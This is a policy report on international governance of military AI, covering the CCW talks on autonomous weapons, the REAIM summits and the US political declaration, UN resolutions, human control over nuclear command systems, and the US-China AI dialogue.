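The objecting states had explained in September why they saw no need to hurry. Russia's delegate found no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. He wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The American delegate wanted to spend several years clarifying how existing law applies, and suggested that governments voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

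The claim that autonomous weapons could reduce harm has some basis, since a machine does not shoot out of panic or revenge. But it depends on how the weapons perform in cities full of civilians, and armies rarely publish test results that show this. If the expert group gets no such evidence during its two years, the doubters will have little reason to change their minds.

### Who prevented a stronger result

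Press accounts differ on how much Russia alone is to blame. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian report relaying the Guardian's coverage, says Russia led the opposition. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had not acted in good faith, while the Americans had looked for a text everyone could accept. UNN's *The United States, Russia and Israel blocked restrictions on “killer robots”*, a Ukrainian report relaying Euronews's coverage, blames all three countries.

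These accounts partly describe different things. Russia stands out for obstruction, which took up days of the conference. But the United States also opposed binding rules, so a mandate to negotiate a treaty would probably have failed even if Russia had not attended. With less delay, the parties might have agreed on a shorter timetable or completed their review of the convention. There is less evidence about Israel, because reports record its position but little of what its diplomats did during the week.

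Reports also contradict one another about France and Germany. Antena 3 lists both among the countries that resisted binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. IBTimes UK, relaying the American broadcaster NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating it. France's statement in September fits neither description exactly. Its delegate said the next mandate could be for negotiations, but that he was ready to accept whatever could win consensus. Journalists could have heard different answers depending on whether they asked what France wanted or the minimum it would accept.

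The week probably did little to build trust. Diplomats who believed that Russia was acting in bad faith presumably became less confident that it would keep a treaty. The American position was at least consistent. The United States accepted the elements in September because they did not bind it, voted against negotiations in October, and opposed binding rules in November.

### A treaty without the military powers

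Supporters of a ban could negotiate one outside the CCW, as governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban elsewhere, and 122 had signed it by the end of 1997. After the CCW's parties failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions in November 2006, Norway began a separate process. Governments adopted a ban on cluster munitions in Dublin in May 2008, 15 months after that process's first meeting. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who was involved in those negotiations, says a treaty on autonomous weapons would also take 15 months.

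The mine ban changed what armies did. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States used hardly any after 1991, although it never joined. But such restraint is fragile when a neighbour does not share it, as in a stag hunt, where each player gains from cooperating only if the others do too. Russia has used both mines and cluster munitions in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine ban because they fear a Russian attack.

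Autonomous weapons would be harder to ban this way. Public outrage was a major force in the campaign against landmines, but it depends on people being able to recognise a violation. Anyone can photograph a landmine, while autonomy may be only a setting in a drone's software, and outsiders can seldom tell after a strike whether a person chose the target. The main developers of autonomous weapons also expect far more from them than they ever did from mines, and a treaty would not bind those that did not join.

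A treaty that some states refuse to join could still bind the others. Most armies buy their weapons abroad, and a treaty could stop its parties from buying, selling or financing the weapons it prohibits. That would slow the spread of these weapons to smaller armies and perhaps to armed groups. States can also join later. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. China abstained from that vote but joined the treaty in 2020. Russia has never joined, and the United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it.

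A breakaway treaty would probably start with fewer countries than the Assembly votes suggest. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September against moving them outside the CCW, and South Korea and India also spoke against splitting the work. Panama raised another option, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The parties would probably still need consensus to adopt one, so a single country could still block it.

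The possibility that countries will leave the Geneva talks may be useful even if none do. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some might pursue a treaty elsewhere if the parties could not agree, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Russia called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", which is understandable because it has a veto in Geneva. To keep the talks there, the objectors have to concede enough that other governments keep attending. This may be partly why they accepted the elements in September and a new mandate in November, though neither government has said so.

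For now, the expert group's mandate gives hesitant governments a reason to wait until 2028. Waiting could make a ban harder to agree on, because states accept one more easily before their armies buy the weapons and build plans around them, as happened with blinding lasers. But a treaty that Austria and Brazil could finish in 15 months would do little to restrain Russia or the United States. Such a treaty makes most sense as a way to limit the spread of autonomous weapons, and the case for it will be stronger if the expert group reaches 2028 without agreeing on an instrument.

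## Voluntary rules for military AI

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still publish voluntary rules and invite others to endorse them. Since 2023 they have written several such texts on military AI, covering autonomous weapons, targeting software, logistics and many other uses. These texts have so far not spread faster than treaties, even though a government can endorse one without changing its laws or asking its parliament. The landmine treaty collected 122 signatures in little more than a year, about twice as many as any voluntary text on military AI has. The voluntary texts have attracted some governments that never joined the mine ban, including the United States and, once, China, but neither country endorsed the latest one.

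### The American declaration

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The revised version, published in November, lists ten measures for armed forces. Under these measures, militaries should check that new AI weapons are lawful, and senior officials should oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. Engineers should build each system for a defined purpose, document how it works and test it throughout its life. Operators should learn its limits and guard against automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestions without checking them. Commanders should be able to switch the system off if it behaves unexpectedly.

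By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration. Most were European countries or American partners elsewhere, such as Israel, Japan and South Korea. China, India and Russia did not endorse it. The endorsers met near Washington in March 2024 and formed working groups, but the change of US president in January 2025 left the project without an obvious sponsor.

The declaration's standing under the Trump administration is uncertain. A government can stop acting on a political declaration without telling anyone, whereas a party to the mine ban must give six months' notice before leaving. The administration has opposed or avoided similar efforts at the UN and elsewhere, so it is probably not very committed to this one. But much of the text came from existing Pentagon policies, so American forces could keep following most of it under those policies, at least until the Pentagon changes them.

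### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Hague conference was also the first REAIM summit, hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each of the three summits so far has produced a text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Governments present | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
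| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first text, the Call to Action published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023), mostly described the problem. It acknowledged that military AI carries risks "many of which we cannot foresee to date" and stressed that armed forces should use AI responsibly and within the law. The second, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, known as the Blueprint for Action, went further by encouraging states to adopt national strategies and rules and stating that humans remain responsible for what AI does in war.

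Spain postponed the third summit, planned for September 2025, by five months. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, suggests that governments lost momentum during the delay. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about 1,200 people came to A Coruña and that the declaration lacked the support of a majority of the states represented. More governments signed afterwards. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 signatories, including the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan.

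The summits' most ambitious product was *Responsible by Design*, a report the Global Commission (GC REAIM) published in September 2025. RSIS finds that the A Coruña text adopted two of the report's five main recommendations, which were to root military AI in law and ethics and to guarantee human responsibility through national policy. The text left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of the last two because they would have cost money.

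*GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit*, published by HCSS, the Dutch institute that supports the Commission, cites the summit text's mention of the Commission's report as proof that the report contributed directly to policy. In that text, the states only "take note" of the report, the same noncommittal wording as in the New Delhi declaration. The claim still has some basis, because the states also adopted the report's central phrase, inviting one another to make military AI "responsible by design".

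### What the states agreed in A Coruña

Pathways to Action, a text of 28 paragraphs, was meant to turn the principles of the first two summits into practical steps for armed forces. It recommends that they involve the people who will use an AI system in its development and testing, and train them before they use it in an operation. Armed forces should also keep records that let investigators reconstruct what went wrong. They should protect their data from poisoning, the planting of false examples so that a model learns the wrong lesson. Each defence ministry could appoint a senior official to coordinate this work.

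REAIM's wording is often cautious. It invites states to "consider" risk assessments before using AI, so a government could comply by considering one and deciding against it. The text is firmer on legal reviews and tells states to conduct them, but only as their existing obligations require. It also says software that advises commanders should support human judgement, not replace it. How much a person should do depends on the circumstances, including how tired they are.

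Beyond national measures, the states encouraged one another to voluntarily exchange information about their policies, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis.

### Why so many governments did not sign

Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports no explanation from either the American or the Chinese government. The closest to an American reason comes from the UN, where the United States had voted against a resolution on the same subject two months earlier. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the US delegation's warning that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with centralised control. On this view, a state can object even to a mild text because of what may follow it.

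China's reasons are harder to infer. It neither opposed that resolution nor abstained on it, so it probably doesn't object to discussing military AI. It may prefer the UN to a summit series that American allies run.

Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) says the American and Chinese refusals almost certainly made other countries hesitate. That is plausible, but the article cites no government that said so.

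Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) who advised the organisers, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even though the text was not binding. She attended all five regional consultations that the REAIM hosts and their partners held in 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, which gave her unusually good access to governments' views. Officials answered a common set of questions in plenary and small groups, then worked through a fictional scenario with people from companies, universities and campaign groups.

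Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises accounts of the first two summits. Many of the obstacles had nothing to do with strategy. Some governments had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international one first. Some saw the Seoul text only when they arrived, too late to get approval from several ministries at home. Sometimes the hosts invited two ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them. Delegates also had trouble with visas and with working in English.

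States also objected on principle. Many wanted to keep formal talks within the UN, partly because small foreign ministries don't have the resources to follow two sets of meetings. Some regarded REAIM as a Western project and suspected double standards. Several Latin American governments feared that the Seoul text's reference to nuclear weapons would legitimise them.

Afina concludes that a missing signature does not necessarily show a lack of political will, since many states that rejected the Seoul text kept coming to the consultations. She usually attributes views to "a number of states" without naming or counting them, so it is unclear how many governments had each reason for not signing. Still, a summit host could remove several of these obstacles by sending out the draft three months earlier.

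### Where the regions differ

Governments in every region told UNIDIR that military AI must comply with international law, that companies should take part in the discussion and that general principles now need to become practical procedures. They disagreed more about which dangers to prioritize.

African officials worried most about armed groups and criminal gangs getting hold of AI. Several states in the West Asia and Middle East group, which included Pakistan, feared that AI could speed up a conventional war until it became nuclear. Participants in the European and North American meeting said the war in Ukraine created pressure to build AI weapons quickly. Latin American governments were interested in AI for logistics and civil protection because their armed forces often have duties such as disaster relief and building airports.

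States disagree about what "responsible" means. Several, particularly in Latin America, argued that making weapons more lethal can't count as an opportunity in a discussion about responsibility. Some other governments said that, given how countries now fight, developing military AI is the responsible thing to do, provided it stays within the law. If a text leaves the word undefined, both groups could sign it while promising different things.

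Most of the states consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, so their immediate difficulty is often with a supplier rather than an enemy. If an imported targeting product fails, the buyer may not know what data the company trained it on or whether it can claim compensation. Arguello's *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction* offers such governments five questions to ask before they sign a contract. At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies and invited them to help develop the guidelines (UNIDIR 2026).

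### Would restraint help an adversary?

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Waldersee that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to be more restricted than their adversaries. The Conversation gives this fear as the main reason for the lack of agreement. But most of the measures in the A Coruña text do not create a prisoner's dilemma, because an army would benefit from following them whatever its rival did.

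| Commitment | What it could cost an army | What the army gains even if its rivals ignore the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Delay before troops get a product, and again after a major update | Fewer failures in battle and fewer attacks on its own side |
| Legal review | A weapon it has to redesign or abandon | Fewer unlawful strikes, and less trouble with allies |
| Training | Time and money | Operators who notice when the software is wrong |
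| Human responsibility | Little if an officer answers for the result, more if a person must approve every strike | Someone with a reason to find and correct mistakes |
| Record-keeping | Files that an enemy could steal or a prosecutor could request | Quicker diagnosis of what went wrong |

Poorly tested weapons and poorly trained crews can kill friendly forces. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot batteries, which can identify and engage incoming missiles largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. British investigators partly blamed the loss of the Tornado on the criteria the battery used to recognise a hostile missile and on its crew's training. Better criteria and training would have helped the coalition even if Iraq had not tested its own weapons.

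The strongest argument against lengthy testing is that it delays software soldiers need quickly. In Ukraine both armies change their drones' software within weeks as the enemy learns to jam them, so software that took a year to certify would no longer work when soldiers received it. At the summit's opening panel, someone proposed shortening military procurement for this reason. Just Security published a reply that called the idea shortsighted, because procurement takes time partly so that engineers can verify that a product works. The states in A Coruña allowed for both concerns by asking for tests proportionate to the benefits and risks. A small change to a reconnaissance drone would then need much less testing than new targeting software.

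Legal review is an even smaller burden, because many governments are already obliged to conduct it. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

The commitment to human judgement is the one most likely to make a state lose a military advantage, and the size of the loss depends on the target. Suppose an enemy rocket launcher stays in place for ten minutes after firing. Software finds it in two minutes, and a missile needs four to reach it, which leaves four minutes for a person to check the target. With a three-minute check, the missile still arrives in time, but a six-minute check lets the launcher escape. If the enemy learns to leave after five minutes, there is no time for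 any check. This time limit doesn't apply to a bridge, because it can't move.

The A Coruña text does not go as far as requiring a person to approve each strike. Ermert quotes Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, as saying that the principle of a human triggering every weapon is outdated and no longer holds even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that assign responsibility along the whole chain of command instead. Armies can accept such rules more easily, but the rules would not stop them from letting software choose targets.

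Fear of helping an adversary is therefore a weak reason to refuse this text, though it may be a better reason to refuse the binding rules that could follow. A government that endorses voluntary testing today gives its critics a standard to hold it to, and may face pressure to make that standard binding. The list of signatories partly supports this explanation. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which left the mine ban out of fear of Russia, co-sponsored the UN resolution on military AI in December 2025 but had not endorsed the more practical A Coruña text by July 2026. Finland also left the mine ban but endorsed the A Coruña text, so fear of Russia can't be the whole explanation.

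States also benefit when their rivals test military AI carefully. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The accident killed nobody and did not involve AI, but Pakistan would have been safer if India's procedures had been better. An army can reduce this kind of danger even if it and its neighbour don't trust each other.

Endorsing the text also does little to build trust. If an army benefits from testing its own systems, a promise to test is weak evidence that its government would show restraint when it could gain by cheating. To send what Kydd calls costly signals, states would have to make harder commitments, such as giving up a fast but unreliable weapon, and no REAIM text includes such a commitment.

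### The General Assembly takes up military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN, where every state could take part. In November 2024 the General Assembly's First Committee approved their draft by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly adopted it in December as resolution 79/239, encouraging states to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons.

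Few governments submitted views. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, of which 31 came from member states, fewer than a fifth of the number that had voted to request them. A similar request about autonomous weapons the year before had drawn views from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues think governments have less developed positions on military AI as a whole, which fits what officials told UNIDIR about missing national policies.

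Guterres published the results in June 2025. States hoped that AI would make armed forces faster and more accurate, but feared that it would leave less time to decide on targets and increase the risk of unintended escalation. They named 11 priorities for further talks, including common definitions and data handling. Some complained that efforts outside the UN, such as REAIM and the American declaration, could fragment the work. Guterres recommended a dedicated process on military AI that would be open to all states.

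In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5. The resolution arranged only three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The sponsors kept nearly all the support they had for the 2024 text but lost that of the United States, the country with the most advanced AI.

India voted for the resolution but abstained on two of its paragraphs. According to *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, India abstained because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept that human rights law creates obligations there. The difference could matter in practice, because human rights law generally permits killing only as a last resort, while humanitarian law lets an army attack enemy soldiers who pose no immediate threat.

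UN members discussed military AI from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) recounts that four months earlier, American forces had begun using an AI product, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants broadly agreed that more talks would be useful, but reached no consensus on what else to do. India's ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. States had accepted almost the same words for autonomous weapons in 2019.

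South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare follow-up steps for the Assembly's autumn session, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to send the First Committee a factual summary. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could develop into a single forum for the whole subject, though the number of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance would make this difficult. A UN forum would satisfy many of the governments that distrust REAIM, but it would also make REAIM's purpose less certain. The A Coruña summit ended without naming a host for a fourth REAIM summit.

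### Have the declarations changed what armies do?

Several officials at the 2025 consultations told UNIDIR that the first two summit texts had informed their national policies, guidelines for their armed forces and legal reviews of weapons. Progress seemed clearest in Africa, where many of the strategies that deal with military AI date from 2024 and 2025. Participants credited the REAIM consultations held in 2024 for this progress.

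This evidence is thin, consisting mainly of what officials said about their own governments at meetings organised by the countries that run REAIM. South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and UNIDIR has advised every summit host. Afina's long account of complaints about REAIM makes her report more credible, but the report can't show what states would have done without the summits.

The timing is not conclusive either, because many governments were writing AI strategies in those years for commercial reasons. The report names eight countries whose strategies came up in the discussions, though some of these were general plans that might apply to armed forces. Of these countries, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines later endorsed the A Coruña text, while Azerbaijan, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan and Vietnam had not by July 2026. Countries evidently write strategies whether or not they endorse the text,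 but the summits could still have influenced what the strategies contain.

In the richest armed forces, national policy may have shaped the international rules, rather than the reverse. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and NATO did so in 2021, before either the American declaration or the first REAIM summit. These governments had already decided at home much of what they later agreed to internationally. The international rules can still help a defence ministry with three officials working on AI, because copying a testing procedure is easier than inventing one.

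Contracts, training manuals and legal reviews would provide better evidence. A researcher could use them to compare states that endorsed a text with similar states that did not, and see whether the endorsers began to demand test results from suppliers or rejected a product that failed. Armies keep many of these documents secret, and neither the American declaration nor the REAIM texts require armies to disclose them.

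## Human control over nuclear weapons

The narrowest norm on military AI between rival powers is that people, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping accepted it in one sentence in Lima in November 2024. A year later, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against a more detailed UN General Assembly text on the subject.

### From London to Lima

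In June 2022 Britain promised in its defence AI strategy to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. It also encouraged other nuclear-armed states to make similar commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

Two months later, Britain, France and the United States made a joint pledge at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under this 1968 treaty, most countries forgo nuclear weapons, while the five that already had them promise to pursue disarmament. The three governments said they would maintain human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the pledge also covers the warnings and advice a leader receives before deciding.

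The United States put the same commitment in the first version of its declaration on military AI in February 2023, but dropped it from the November version. It reappeared in the REAIM text of September 2024, which China did not endorse.

China accepted a shorter statement two months later. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents accepted "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before.

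The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China did not promise in it that people would also control the steps that inform that decision or carry it out.

### Where the other nuclear-armed states stand

In 2025, the General Assembly credited only Britain, China, France and the United States with such declarations. India has since endorsed the principle. Its delegate told the First Committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Israel is unlikely to do the same in public, because it has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

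Russia's absence matters most, since it and the United States have by far the largest arsenals. In its statement to the 2026 NPT conference, the EU welcomed the existing pledges and appealed to Russia and the other nuclear-armed states.

Russia also inherited a partly automatic command system called Perimeter from the Soviet Union. According to people who worked on it, leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the general staff, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. This arrangement might satisfy the Lima sentence, because a person would still decide whether to launch. But an officer who had just learned from a machine that Moscow was destroyed would have little reason to refuse.

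Biden made the Lima statement with two months left in office. The Trump administration has not publicly withdrawn it, but does not appear to have reaffirmed it with China. Trump and Xi discussed nuclear weapons in Beijing in May 2026 but made no progress on the questions before the NPT conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Trump said afterwards that he didn't "want to say anybody committed".

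Each country also has a domestic policy that supports human control. A US law of December 2024 says that military AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. In a white paper of November 2025, China said that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. The Chinese wording is broader than the Lima sentence but does not single out the decision to launch.

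### From a warning to a launch

Suppose a country's satellites detect what look like missiles heading towards it. Several things have to happen before its leader can order a response, and AI could influence most of them.

| Step | What happens | What AI could change | Which pledge covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars later track the missiles | Which signals count as missiles and which as sunlight or fires | Perhaps the 2022 joint pledge |
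| Data fusion | Software combines the reports into one picture | Whether several faint signals appear as an attack | Perhaps the 2022 joint pledge |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading | The probability they see on their screens | The 2022 joint pledge |
| Advice | Commanders present options to the leader | Which options appear, and with what predicted losses | The 2022 joint pledge |
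| Decision | The leader chooses | Nothing directly, if the leader keeps the promise | The 2022 joint pledge and the Lima statement |
| Transmission | Crews receive the order and check that it is genuine | How the order crosses damaged networks, and whether software flags it as false | The 2022 joint pledge |

A leader could keep the Lima promise and still be responding to a false warning of attack from software, by choosing from a software-generated list of options.

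Nuclear forces already use AI, at least in the United States. The commander of American nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission, according to *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Daryl Kimball published by the Arms Control Association, which he directs. The commander was referring to the analysis of large amounts of data and did not say that AI advises on launches.

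Data fusion carries a less obvious danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that satellites detect 99 per cent of real attacks but also raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 100 million days, the satellites would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real.

Adding a radar of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to the satellites', would make alarms much more reliable. Both systems would detect about 980 of the attacks, but they would raise a false alarm on the same day only about 100 times, so an alarm from both would be real about 91 per cent of the time.

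Suppose instead that one AI model interprets the data from both, and half of its mistakes with the satellites recur with the radar. There would be about 50,000 joint false alarms, and an alarm from both would be real only about 2 per cent of the time. The officer would see two confirmations on the screen either way. Staff at real warning centres know more than this, including whether a political crisis is under way, but the second sensor is still much less useful if the model repeats its mistakes from the first.

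### Automation bias and lost minutes

People are supposed to catch such mistakes, but automation bias can lead them to accept a machine's errors and overlook problems it does not report. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task and an automated aid that was right most of the time. Many followed the aid's mistaken advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

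The best-known case of someone dismissing a warning system's alert dates from September 1983, when a Soviet system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm. He expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he did not trust the new system. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket engines. An officer might find it harder to dismiss an alert from a system that had been right for ten years.

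A president warned of a nuclear attack may have under ten minutes to decide how to respond. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take less than 15. Officers need part of that time to assess the warning and transmit any order.

AI could restore some of this time. If it cut an assessment from five minutes to one, the president would gain four minutes. But commanders might use the saved time to act sooner, and Kimball warns that a faster pace could weaken human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. AI that helps an army find an enemy's hidden missile launchers also gives the enemy a reason to fire before it loses them. A country could then lose the time it saved in its own command centre because its rival is more afraid.

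### The General Assembly's resolution

Mexico proposed the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Members demanded that people keep control and oversight of all such systems. They also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that rule out autonomous decisions to use nuclear weapons and, where national security allows, to tell other governments how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding, although it uses the word "demands".

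The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China voted neither for nor against it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted no.

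Britain, France and the United States opposed a resolution that cited their own promises with approval. Klare links the American vote to the Trump administration's general hostility to global rules on AI. Similar hostility can't explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed or abstained on the broader resolution on military AI that the Assembly passed the same day. They probably objected to something in the nuclear resolution itself.

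One likely reason is the resolution's scope. The 2022 pledge covers actions "critical" to a nuclear decision and lets each government judge which actions those are. The resolution covers every step in the table and whole communications networks. A government that let AI reroute messages around a broken cable might worry that others would accuse it of giving up human control.

The resolution also begins by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Countries that rely on nuclear deterrence tend to resist such language, even when they agree with the practical request that follows. At the 2026 NPT conference, France refused to accept even a reference to the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

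Publishing policies is also difficult because a state may want its enemies to be unsure how it would respond if an attack killed its leaders. A detailed account of its command system would reduce that uncertainty and might help an enemy choose targets. The resolution's national security exception partly addresses this concern, but a government that used it too freely would report little.

### The 2026 review conference

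Members of the NPT had a chance to agree on something more specific when they met in New York for four weeks in April and May 2026. A working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to commit jointly to human control and not to interfere with nuclear command systems. The second request made sense because human control is of little use if a cyberattack has falsified the information the human sees.

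The draft of 13 May mentioned the risks of AI, and the next draft called for "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". Elbahtimy (2026) found in *One Day To Go* that the draft of 21 May removed this phrase and left only a reference to discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

The news site InDepthNews reports that Russia alone opposed the wording on AI in earlier drafts. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, write that all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the document. Both accounts could be right. Russia may have been the only state to object openly to the AI paragraph, and the other four may have had little reason to defend it if removing it made the document less demanding.

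The conference worked by consensus and ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on how the text should describe Iran's nuclear programme. The paragraph would therefore not have been adopted even if it had been kept. The next review conference is due in 2031.

In December 2026, 75 countries at a review conference of the nuclear ban treaty called for full human control over nuclear weapons, according to ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

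### A promise that needs little trust

The United States and China could agree in Lima partly because the rule was clear. They did not have to define AI or decide how much of it a radar system could use. Both also wanted to avoid a nuclear war that neither leader had chosen. Each leader had a more personal reason too, since a machine that could launch missiles on its own would take away a leader's most important power.

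They also gave up little by making the promise. Sullivan said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle "a good place to start".

Unlike most restraint between rivals, the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches does not depend on trust, because each country has good reason to keep it whatever the other does. If China secretly let a machine decide on a launch, the United States would be in more danger, but it would not become safer by doing the same.

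A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want nuclear retaliation to be automatic instead of leaving the decision to people, so that an enemy could not prevent it by killing those leaders. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system of this kind because warning times were shrinking. The United States did not adopt the idea, but a more vulnerable government might find it more attractive.

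No outsider could tell whether a state had kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count warheads, but the software that links a warning to a launch is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Opening it to inspectors could show an enemy how to disable it, and engineers could change the code after the inspectors left. Even a complete copy of the software would not show whether the person making the final decision had weighed the evidence or merely approved what was on the screen.

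The Lima statement therefore gives the United States and China little reason to trust each other to keep a more demanding promise. It is probably more useful inside each government, where an officer who opposes automating a launch can point out that the president has already ruled it out.

As another step that would need little trust, the two governments could each promise to process satellite and radar warnings with separate software, and have separate teams interpret them, before an alarm reaches the leader. Neither could check that the other had kept its promise, but a government that kept its own would be less likely to start a war by mistake, even if the other had lied.

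## The AI talks between the United States and China

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but the two governments then let the talks lapse for two years. In September 2026 they agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel, a line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. They have not said publicly what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

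### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, four weeks after the new American limits on chip sales. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency line for AI. The presidents authorised talks between officials, who met in Geneva the following May.

Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a "trap".

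The Chinese account differs from the American one mainly in emphasis. After the meeting, China's Foreign Ministry called the exchange professional and constructive. It said its delegates had asked for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Both accounts mention export controls, which the Americans considered a change of subject but the Chinese probably considered the main issue.

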